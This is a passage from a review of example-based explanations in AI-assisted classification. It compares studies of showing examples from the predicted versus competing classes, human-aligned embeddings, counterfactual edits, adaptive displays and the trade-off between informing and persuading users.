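In a further experiment, 80 students only had to say whether a new painting was by an artist they had studied. They recognised 77% of the paintings by artists whose work had been mixed with others' during study and 67% of those by artists whose work had been grouped together, with similar rates of false recognition. Mixing therefore helped students learn the styles as well as the names that went with them.

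Mixing also leaves more time between two paintings by the same artist, and spacing out study generally improves memory. Kang and Pashler (2012) argue in *Learning Painting Styles* that spacing helps when it promotes "discriminative contrast", meaning that learners see different categories close enough together to compare them. If so, the benefit comes from the other artists' paintings, not the delay.

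Grouping can still work better in other cases. In a 1956 experiment cited by Kornell and Bjork, Kurtz and Hovland taught people categories of simple drawings. A "Kem", for instance, was any drawing with a circle near the top. People did better when they saw the members of a category together, probably because a rule like that is easy to find by looking for what the Kems share.

The students were poor judges of what had helped them. In the first experiment, 78% did better on the artists they had seen mixed, but 78% said that grouping was as good as mixing or better. At least 56% must therefore have done better with mixing without noticing. A similar illusion might have contributed to the higher ratings for normative examples in the drawing game, where no test checked what the players had learned.

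### One pair may not be enough

A direct test of the two kinds of comparison gave less encouraging results. Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, asked people to work out how two kinds of invented robot differed, with four "Glorps" and four "Drents" on the screen throughout. Body shape was an obvious clue, but it sorted only six of the eight robots correctly. The subtler rule that sorted all eight was that Glorps had feet with pointed bottoms and Drents had feet with flat ones.

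Each robot had its own foot shape, which made the perfect rule hard to find from a single pair. Someone who compares a Glorp with triangular feet to one with diamond-shaped feet sees a difference and may dismiss feet as a clue. The person is likely to notice that every foot ends in a point only after looking at all four Glorps, and can then confirm that this matters by looking at the Drents.

In the first experiment, with 157 people, telling participants to compare pairs of robots from the same category made them less likely to find a perfect rule. In a supplementary experiment, comparing pairs from different categories worked no better than comparing pairs from the same one. In the second main experiment, with 497 people, adding comparisons between categories to those within a category again made no significant difference. Among people told to make comparisons, those who compared whole groups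 found a perfect rule more often than those who compared pairs (p = 0.003). In the third experiment, with 284 people, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.34).

One result does favour contrasts. In the second experiment, people who reported comparing robots across categories more often were more likely to have found a perfect rule (p = 0.004), while comparing robots within a category was not significantly associated with success (p = 0.16). But finding the rule may have led people to compare across categories, since someone who has just noticed the pointed feet will naturally check the other category. The instructions may also have had little effect because all eight robots were always visible, so everyone could make whatever comparisons they liked.

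The robot case suggests that showing one picture per class has a weakness. A single pear and a single avocado differ in many ways, some of them accidental, and the viewer can't tell which differences would hold for another pear.

All these experiments measured learning over many items, but a user of decision support has to judge a single item. Kornell and Bjork's students studied 72 paintings for over three and a half minutes, and the people who studied the robots had between 6 and 11 minutes for eight pictures. In Ford and Keane's tests with Kannada digits, people spent around 15 seconds on each decision. The learning experiments show which comparisons contain useful information, but not whether a hurried user would extract it.

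### Training a model on what looks similar to people

Liu and colleagues did test single decisions, using the embedding they had trained on human judgements of similarity as well as on class labels.

To collect the judgements, they showed online workers a reference picture with two others and asked which of the two looked more like it. Each answer gives a triplet (r, a, b), in which people judged picture a to be closer to the reference r than picture b was. Eighty people supplied 4,000 triplets of butterflies and moths, and 100 people supplied 2,000 triplets of chest X-rays. The model then learned by minimising a combined loss:

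loss = λ × [−Σ log p(y | x)] + (1 − λ) × [Σ max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)]

The first bracket is the usual loss for a classifier. It sums the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class y over the labelled pictures. The second bracket covers the triplets, where d is the distance between two pictures in the embedding. A triplet adds nothing to the loss if a is at least 1 unit closer to r than b is. Suppose a is 3 units from the reference and b is 2. The order is wrong, and the loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If training moves a to a distance of 2 and b to 2.5, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.5. With a at 2 and b at 4, the loss is zero.

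The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. The model is an ordinary classifier at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it learns only similarity and can't assign classes. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for the experiments with people.

They also tried removing every triplet in which people had preferred a picture from the wrong class, and used this filtered version for the butterflies and moths. The filter removed 16% of those triplets and would remove 21% of the X-ray ones. If the two candidate pictures came from different classes about half the time, as they would if drawn at random from a balanced collection, then people chose the X-ray from the wrong class in roughly 41% of the cases where they could, compared with 50% expected by chance. A similar-looking X-ray is evidently a weak guide to the diagnosis for people without medical training.

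Any benefit from triplets might have come from extra class information, since triplets can reveal which pictures belong to the same class. The researchers checked this in a simulation with two fictional insects and a simulated viewer that judged similarity by a fixed formula. The viewer's accuracy was 89.7% with examples from an ordinary classifier and 72.3% with triplets derived purely from the class labels. It was 96.0% with triplets in which the two candidates always came from the same class, and so could not reveal any labels. In the simulation at least, the improvement came from information about similarity.

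### Nearest, random and furthest examples

In the experiments with people, participants saw a picture to classify, one example of each class and no label from the AI. The examples came from the human-aligned embedding, from an ordinary classifier's embedding or from a random draw within each class. Two more groups saw the persuasive variant, which pairs the nearest example of the predicted class with the furthest example of the other. The percentages of correct answers were:

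| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of each class, human-aligned embedding | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest of each class, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random example of each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest and furthest, human-aligned embedding | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Nearest and furthest, ordinary embedding | 79.5% | 77.0% |

In both tasks, people did better with human-aligned nearest examples than with ordinary nearest examples, by far more than chance would explain. For butterflies and moths, they also did significantly worse with ordinary nearest examples than with random ones. For X-rays, ordinary nearest examples had no detectable benefit over random ones (p = 0.390).

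Each butterfly condition had 30 participants, but the test set had only 40 photographs, a fifth of a collection of 200, so a few odd photographs could have had a noticeable effect. The study also had no group without examples. Many people already have some idea of what a moth looks like, so the ordinary embedding's examples may have left them worse off than seeing no examples.

People using the displays also did not outperform the AI. The classifiers were right about 97% of the time in both tasks, so someone who copied their answers would have diagnosed far more X-rays correctly than people did with the best neutral display (79.1%). The experiment compares ways of choosing examples but doesn't show whether a person with examples adds anything to the classifier.

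The persuasive variant scores highest in the table because it pushes people towards a label that is nearly always right. If people followed right and wrong labels equally often, the 90.0% accuracy on X-rays implies that they followed about 93% of them. With a classifier that was right only 70% of the time, the same behaviour would give 67% accuracy, and people would correct just 7% of the classifier's mistakes. Liu and colleagues advise against using the variant in practice because of this risk of over-reliance.

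### How a careful choice can do worse than a random one

Random examples helped more than one might expect, perhaps because each class in the first task contained only two species (the butterflies were peacocks and ringlets). If the two species are equally common, a random example from the right class shows the same species as the test photograph half the time. People who answered correctly whenever the species matched and guessed otherwise would be right in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of cases, close to the observed 77.5%.

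A display can do worse than that only by misleading people. This can happen when the classifier relies on a feature that viewers ignore. In an invented example, the classifier judges by the antennae, which it scores higher the more typical they are of butterflies, while the viewer judges by how bright the wings are. The photograph to classify shows a butterfly with a brightness of 6 and an antenna score of 6.

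| Training example | Brightness | Antenna score |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly A | 7 | 9 |
| Butterfly B | 5 | 8 |
| Butterfly C | 8 | 10 |
| Butterfly D | 2 | 7 |
| Moth E | 3 | 1 |
| Moth F | 1 | 2 |
| Moth G | 0 | 0 |
| Moth H | 6 | 4 |

The nearest butterfly by antenna score is D, 1 unit away, and the nearest moth is H, 2 units away. The classifier correctly predicts "butterfly", and the system displays D and H. But the viewer sees a dull butterfly and a moth as bright as the photograph, and answers "moth". If the system had picked one butterfly and one moth at random, the butterfly would have been closer in brightness in 11 of the 16 possible pairs, and the viewer would have been right 69% of the time.

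The search worked as its designer intended, since H is the moth that the classifier comes closest to misclassifying. However, a moth with unusual antennae may well be unusual in other ways too, and a randomly chosen moth is more likely to look typical.

Some of Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the contrasting example caused many of the errors in their experiment. With the ordinary embedding, replacing the nearest example of the other class with the furthest one raised accuracy from 60.5% to 79.5%, although the example of the predicted class stayed the same. In a separate test, 30 people compared the two embeddings' examples of the predicted class. They judged the human-aligned embedding's example closer to the photograph only 53% of the time, so the two embeddings' examples were almost equally good.

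But this explanation is unproven, because the researchers did not ask people to compare the examples from the other class. They also used a simulated viewer, trained on the human triplets, to classify the same photographs with each embedding's examples, and it scored 87.5% with both. Real people's scores differed by 35 percentage points between the two embeddings, so something affected them that the model of human similarity did not capture. A designer who tests a display only on simulated users could miss this kind of effect.

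### What people draw when they correct a mistake

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make contrasting examples themselves. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misclassified, along with the wrong label and the right one. The students edited each image on screen to help the classifier label it correctly. Half were also told to make the smallest changes needed. In a pilot, five more students edited 30 misclassified sketches from the Quick, Draw! collection.

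The researchers then compared the results with the output of four algorithms that generate counterfactual images. Three of the algorithms changed the digits much less than people did. Even the students told to change as little as possible, who made smaller edits than the other students, changed the digits more than those three algorithms.

People's edits also made the images clearer examples of the right class. The classifier gave the right class an average probability of 0.94 for the digits people edited, and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' versions. For the sketches, the figures were 0.71 for people and at most 0.34 for the algorithms. When the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels too subtly for anyone to notice.

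The finding that people make large edits is more reliable than the finding that their edits look typical of the class, because Delaney and colleagues averaged all the edited versions of an image before making these comparisons. Averaging tends to cancel out individual quirks, so it may have made the edits look more typical than they were. It can't have exaggerated their size, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual versions are on average.

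Neither finding shows that typical contrasts help people decide. The students didn't know where the classifier's boundary lay, so drawing an unmistakable 5 was a sensible way to make sure the program would read it as a 5. They also knew the right answer, and the examples they drew may not be the ones people need to see when they are still looking for it.

### Borderline or typical?

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) gives evidence that contrasting examples are more useful when they differ only slightly from the user's own case. The 100 people recruited for the study played a game in which they chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed to a pack of aliens, which grew or shrank depending on the diet. After every second round, the players saw which diets would have worked better. One group saw the better diet closest to their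 own that an algorithm could construct, and the other saw only diets from the training data.

Under the game's hidden rule, the second plant made the pack grow only if the diet also had one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four of the fifth. Suppose a player chooses 4, 5, 2, 0 and 1 leaves of the five plants. The closest better diet might be 4, 5, 2, 1 and 1, which shows the player what was missing because only the fourth number changes. A diet from the training data might be 1, 6, 0, 2 and 3. It would also work, but every number is different, so the player can't tell which change mattered.

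Among the 74 players whose data passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest diets ended with larger packs than those who saw real diets, although the researchers had expected the real diets to teach people more. The difference was significant only in the last two of the 12 rounds, and those who saw the closest diets were no better at naming the plants that mattered. The two groups rated the feedback about equally. Delaney and colleagues cite the study as finding no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual, which is consistent with the ratings but not with the difference in pack size.

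The result raises a concern about comparative examples, because they too have to come from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues deliberately removed some of their data so that the two kinds of diet would differ, and a larger collection would contain closer matches. But a classifier for rare birds may have only a few photographs of each species, and the nearest one could differ from the input in pose, lighting and background as well as in the markings that distinguish the species.

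The smallest difference is informative only if people can perceive it, which may explain why the feeding game and the editing study seem to favour opposite kinds of contrast. Players of the feeding game can all see one extra leaf, because it is shown as a number on the screen. In the editing study, altering a few pixels might have changed the classifier's answer but meant nothing to a person, which is why people drew rotor blades instead.

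An older argument for borderline cases comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that handles new problems by looking up similar past ones. In *Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argued that a case between the input and the class boundary can explain a prediction more convincingly than the nearest neighbour. Suppose a system advises admitting a child to hospital because the child is taking 60 breaths a minute. The nearest past case is a child admitted with a rate of 61, but a doctor could object that this child was slightly worse. A child admitted with a rate of 55 is a more convincing example, because if 55 was high enough, so is 60.

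This argument applies only to examples that support the predicted class, and only when they have a feature with a known direction, such as breathing rate, where higher is always worse. Photographs of birds seldom have such a feature. A borderline example from a competing class has the opposite effect. A child sent home with a rate of 58 gives the doctor a reason to doubt the advice, but one sent home with a rate of 30 gives hardly any. A system that shows only typical contrasting examples can therefore make a close decision look easy, much as the persuasive variant does.

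The advantage of typical contrasts is that their differences are more likely to hold for the whole class. A borderline avocado and a borderline pear may differ mainly in a stray pen stroke. But a typical avocado has a stone and a typical pear has a stalk, and a viewer can look for these in the next drawing too.

None of these experiments compared a borderline contrast with a typical one for the same decision. Liu and colleagues' comparison of random and nearest examples is the closest, since a random moth is more likely to be typical than borderline. For butterflies and moths, random examples worked better than the nearest ones from the ordinary embedding but worse than the nearest ones from the human-aligned embedding. This suggests that a borderline contrast works best when people can see both why it resembles the input and how it differs, and that a typical member of the other class is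 safer when they can't.

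## When should an interface show one kind, the other or both?

Examples from competing classes make people doubt the classifier more, and whether that helps depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. With a classifier as accurate as the one in the bird experiment, people would make more correct decisions with examples of the predicted species than with a mixed-class display, and even more if they accepted every label.

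### When extra doubt pays

Half of the labels in the bird experiment were wrong, but in ordinary use Nguyen and colleagues' improved system is right about 88.59% of photographs. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies the experiment's rates to a classifier that is right with probability p:

correct decisions with the mixed-class display = 0.7978p + 0.4931(1 − p)

correct decisions with the single-species display = 0.9099p + 0.2228(1 − p)

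The two are equal when p is 0.707. The mixed-class display also has to beat the option of accepting every label, which gives p correct decisions, and it does so only when p is below 0.709. Either way, it pays only if the classifier is right less than about 71% of the time. At an accuracy of 88.59%, 1,000 photographs would turn out like this:

| | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Correct decisions |
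|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-class display | 58 | 179 | 76.3% |
| Single-species display | 89 | 80 | 83.2% |
| Accept every label | 114 | 0 | 88.6% |
| Reject every label | 0 | 886 | 11.4% |

With the mixed-class display, people accept 31 fewer wrong labels than with the single-species display, but they reject 99 more right ones. The mixed-class display is therefore better if accepting a wrong label does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Above about 12.2 times, however, the least harmful policy is to reject every label, which amounts to not using the classifier.

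A birdwatcher who rejects a right label may lose only a minute checking a field guide, and one who accepts a wrong label may only record the wrong species. Someone who uses a similar app to decide whether a mushroom is edible could be poisoned if they accept a wrong label. For them, accepting a wrong label could easily be more than 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, and even more than 12.2 times. The mixed-class display isn't safe enough for this use, because people who see it still accept half of the wrong labels.

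As classifiers become more accurate, the mixed-class display is justified only at higher cost ratios, because users have more right labels to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to catch. By the same calculation, this display is the best of the four options at 95% accuracy if the ratio is between about 8 and 30, and at 99% if it is between about 41 and 156.

All of this assumes that people would accept and reject labels at the same rates whatever the classifier's accuracy, which is probably false. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people judged reviews with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong. Another, who had made several mistakes alone, began to follow the AI every time. Users of an accurate bird classifier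 might likewise learn to reject fewer labels. A better classifier would also have stopped making the easy mistakes, and people might catch fewer of those that remain.

Even a perfectly adjusted threshold would help very little if accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a right one. In the signal detection calculation, people with the mixed-class display had a sensitivity of 0.82. A viewer with that sensitivity and the best possible threshold for this classifier would accept 99.8% of the right labels and 98.2% of the wrong ones. They would make about five more correct decisions per 10,000 photographs than someone who accepted every label.

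### Showing competitors only in close cases

The 71% threshold also applies to any group of photographs within a collection. A classifier that is right 88.6% of the time overall may do much worse when its two most probable classes have similar probabilities, such as 0.40 and 0.36. An interface could show competitors only in those cases.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 photographs are clear cases, which the classifier labels correctly 96% of the time, and 200 are close cases, which it labels correctly 59% of the time. If the experiment's rates hold for such difficult pictures, the mixed-class display would raise the number of correct decisions on the close cases from 118 to about 135. But if people also check the clear cases with the single-species display, they reject so many correct labels that only 84.1% of all decisions are right. If the system accepts the clear cases without asking anyone,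 90.3% are right. Most of the benefit therefore comes from leaving people out of the clear cases, although nobody then checks the 32 wrong labels among them.

Bansal and colleagues tested an adaptive display of this kind, though with arguments instead of examples. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One display supported the AI's answer by highlighting words in the review or adding a short written argument. Another also supported the second most probable answer. The adaptive display added support for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. About 100 people used each display in each task, and everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence score.

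For the reviews, the researchers set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. The AI was correct on 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold and 18 of the 25 below it. As the researchers had intended, people who saw the adaptive display agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence half than people who saw only the case for its answer. But their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw just the confidence score (p = 0.31 for beers, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for the law questions). Arguments written by a person instead of an algorithm did not significantly improve the result for reviews either.

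One reason is that 18 of the 25 low-confidence answers were right, so a person who doubts all of them equally will do more harm than good. The confidence score had also already shown people when to be careful. In the comments the researchers analysed, 24 participants described their own threshold, such as accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. An adaptive display of examples might add more where the interface has no such score.

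Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, calculated how accurate answers would be if people's answers counted only when the AI's two highest probabilities were close. Twenty students each solved ten visual puzzles with eight possible answers, and saw the AI's answer and the probability it gave to every option. The researchers had chosen puzzles so that the AI was right about six of the ten. The students answered 60.5% correctly. Using the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities differed by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5%.

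The rule's advantage came entirely from the AI's right answers. It kept 95.0% of them, whereas the students had followed 75.8%. It corrected 31.2% of the AI's wrong answers, fewer than the 37.5% that the students corrected. The gain in the invented bird case also comes from protecting right labels. No group of people used the rule, so the figure is a benchmark, not a result from a tested interface. A gap between probabilities also can't reveal confident mistakes. In a second task with law questions, Cohen and colleagues found that the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

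There is a more basic objection to using closeness as the signal, which is that a case can be difficult without the extra information being any help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose showing information according to its expected benefit:

benefit(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Here r₀(x) and r₁(x) are the probabilities that a person will misjudge case x without and with the information, respectively. If the system can show the information in only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to show it where the benefit is largest and never where the benefit is negative.

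In a test on recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people had been right about 79% of the time alone and 76% with an AI's advice on every email. A policy that gave advice on the emails the AI was least certain about never beat 79%. A policy that estimated the benefit of giving advice reached about 81% when it aimed to give advice on 30% of the emails.

A system could use the same method to choose between two displays of examples, with r₀ as the error rate for the single-species display and r₁ as the rate for the mixed-class one. Suppose people misjudge one photograph 60% of the time with the single-species display and 45% with the mixed-class display, a benefit of 15 percentage points. For another photograph, the rate might be 50% with both, and the system would have no reason to add competitors, however uncertain it was. Estimating these rates would require many decisions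 with each display. The bird experiment recorded 1,800 judgements of 600 photographs, or fewer than two per photograph for each display, which is enough for a rough model at best.

A good policy for when to show help can still fail if people ignore advice they didn't ask for. In two further studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared help that the system offered with help that people requested. For noisy photographs, the help was a set of classes likely to include the right one, much like a list of competitors without pictures. People scored 80% when the system decided when to show it and 77% when they decided for themselves (p = 0.025). For emails, the scores were 82% and 83%, which did not differ significantly. People followed the email advice 85% of the time when the system offered it and 96% when they had requested it, which may explain why the policy gave them no advantage.

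### Choosing examples by purpose

Accuracy is only one reason to show examples. A user may also want to know why a label is right, find the cause of a wrong one or learn to tell two classes apart. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects different examples for different purposes.

The method first sorts the training examples with influence functions. An example supports the prediction if the model's error on the input would grow without it, and opposes the prediction if the error would shrink. The method then separates examples that have the predicted label from those that have the other label. In a system that sorts pictures into dogs and fish, and that has predicted "dog", this gives four groups:

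| | Labelled dog | Labelled fish |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction | Support: the input resembles these dogs | Support by contrast: a fish would look more like these |
| Opposes the prediction | Oppose by contrast: a dog would look more like these | Oppose: the input resembles these fish |

The two groups of comparative examples in the right-hand column have opposite effects. A fish that clearly differs from the input strengthens the case for "dog", while a fish that resembles the input weakens it. An instruction to "show a competing class" therefore does not determine whether the display will reassure the user or raise doubts.

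Within each group, the method keeps only examples with unusually strong influence, and then builds a small set with a high total score:

score = Σ (0.2 × strength of influence + 0.8 × similarity to the input) + 0.5 × diversity of the set

Similarity has a larger weight than influence. A hypothetical example with influence 0.9 and similarity 0.3 contributes 0.42 to the sum, while one with influence 0.4 and similarity 0.8 contributes 0.72. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between members of the set, so near-duplicates lower the score.

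For a correct prediction, the user sees the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous one, the user sees the "support" and "oppose" groups, to compare the best case for each label. For a wrong one, the user sees all four groups. In one such case, the system had labelled a picture of a fish as a dog. The supporting dogs and opposing fish all appeared with people, while the supporting fish did not. The model had apparently learned to associate people with dogs, and the researchers found other pictures of fish with people that it had misclassified.

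Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers, 16 with advanced knowledge of machine learning and 17 with less, to rate explanations of all three kinds. The percentages who agreed that an explanation helped them understand the prediction were:

| | Advanced | Less advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 88% | 87% |
| Wrong prediction | 88% | 67% |
| Ambiguous prediction | 69% | 73% |

The supporting examples with the predicted label were the most popular group, with 80% to 100% agreement depending on the case and the participants' knowledge. Agreement for the other three groups ranged from 60% to 81%. All participants said that contrast had improved their understanding. But they did not have to make any decisions, and the researchers deliberately left out other methods because participants might have guessed which one they were supposed to prefer. The study therefore shows that people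 liked the explanations, but it doesn't show that they worked better than a simpler display. The method has also been tried only on two-class problems.

The main difficulty in decision support is that choosing the right groups of examples requires knowing whether the prediction is correct. A developer with the true label knows this, but a person checking an unfamiliar bird doesn't. If a designer treats every confident prediction as correct, the interface will show only supporting evidence when the classifier is confident but wrong. The pairing for ambiguous predictions is safer because it includes evidence against the predicted label.

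People without technical knowledge also want different examples for different purposes. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 of them about four imagined AI systems for estimating house prices, predicting diabetes, driving a car and identifying birds for a biology exam. Participants chose among cards showing different kinds of explanation. They used similar examples to check a prediction, especially one they disagreed with. One said that if their own answer appeared among the similar examples, they could judge whether the AI was completely unreliable or only needed improvement. Others found it confusing when similar birds had different labels, and one complained of "too many choices".

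Some participants valued counterfactual examples for telling two birds apart. These examples showed a bird of another species with the differences highlighted. One participant said this helped them remember the different features, but would also make them "remember the wrong thing". Jin and colleagues suggest showing such examples on request instead of at the start, and letting the user name the alternative. Someone who thinks the bird is a blue grosbeak could then compare it with one, even if the classifier doesn't rank that species highly. The participants were responding to mock-ups with placeholder content, so their preferences are useful for deciding what to test but don't show which display leads to better decisions.

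Microsoft's design guidance similarly recommends showing an initial set of examples, with more available on demand. It also recommends a varied selection that shows different ways items can resemble the input, but it does not specify whether the examples should come from the predicted class or its competitors. For the bird classifier, an interface could start with one example of the predicted species and offer the competitors behind a button. The email study suggests that people take more notice of help they have asked for. However, someone who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to press the button.

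### Showing examples without the label

An interface can also leave out the classifier's answer, as neutral decision support does. Bansal and colleagues suggest an AI that summarises the best evidence for every option without making a prediction. They want to avoid anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. A person can hardly judge the picture independently when the label is already on the screen.

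Their own study gives this idea some support. In the review tasks, the AI's highlights appeared directly on the text, and more people started from the AI's answer than used it to check their own. In the law task, the AI's answer was in a separate panel, and checking was more common. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the layout may not be the cause.

Leaving out the label deprives users of useful advice when the classifier is better than they are, as it was in Liu and colleagues' X-ray test. Omitting it makes more sense when users and the classifier are about equally good, or when users must be able to justify their decisions independently. Decisions also take longer without a label because users can't simply confirm an answer.

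A compromise is to ask for the person's answer before revealing the label. Cohen and colleagues did this with 27 students and the same kind of visual puzzle. The students were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. When a student's first answer differed from the AI's, students with the lowest confidence in their answer switched 81.8% of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 35.9% of the time. Answering first lets people form an independent opinion, but some will keep it when they shouldn't. An explanation shown after the AI's answer raised the students' confidence without improving their accuracy.

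### When a display is chosen to raise trust

Microsoft lists building users' trust among the benefits of example-based explanations. Normative examples are an obvious way to do this, since players of the drawing game rated the recogniser as more capable after seeing them. The objection is that choosing a display because it raises trust is persuasion, since the same pictures could raise trust in a worse recogniser just as much.

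Bansal and colleagues similarly argue that explanations in decision support should inform people instead of just convincing them, and they find it ethically troubling if explanations merely soothe doctors into agreeing with a computer. Their example of a useful explanation comes from a medical model that had learned to treat a history of asthma as a sign of lower risk of death from pneumonia. Its explanations let doctors see this and suspect that the model had picked up a misleading pattern, which would count as a failure if the interface were judged by how much trust it produced.

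If a classifier is right 88.6% of the time and people reject many of its correct labels, a display that persuades them to accept every label will improve their decisions on average, as the calculation at the start of this section shows. But that is a reason to tell people how accurate the classifier is, or to use its labels without human review. If the person is there to catch the classifier's mistakes, a display that persuades them to accept every label prevents them from doing so while leaving them responsible for the result.

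Comparative examples can persuade people in the opposite direction, toward doubting the AI's prediction. Much of their apparent benefit in the bird experiment came from making people more suspicious, and people might have been just as suspicious of a better classifier. Nguyen and colleagues warn that showing several classes might lower people's confidence enough to harm their decisions, particularly when time is short and the stakes are high. Designers therefore have to measure sensitivity as well as bias to find out whether a display informs people or merely persuades them.
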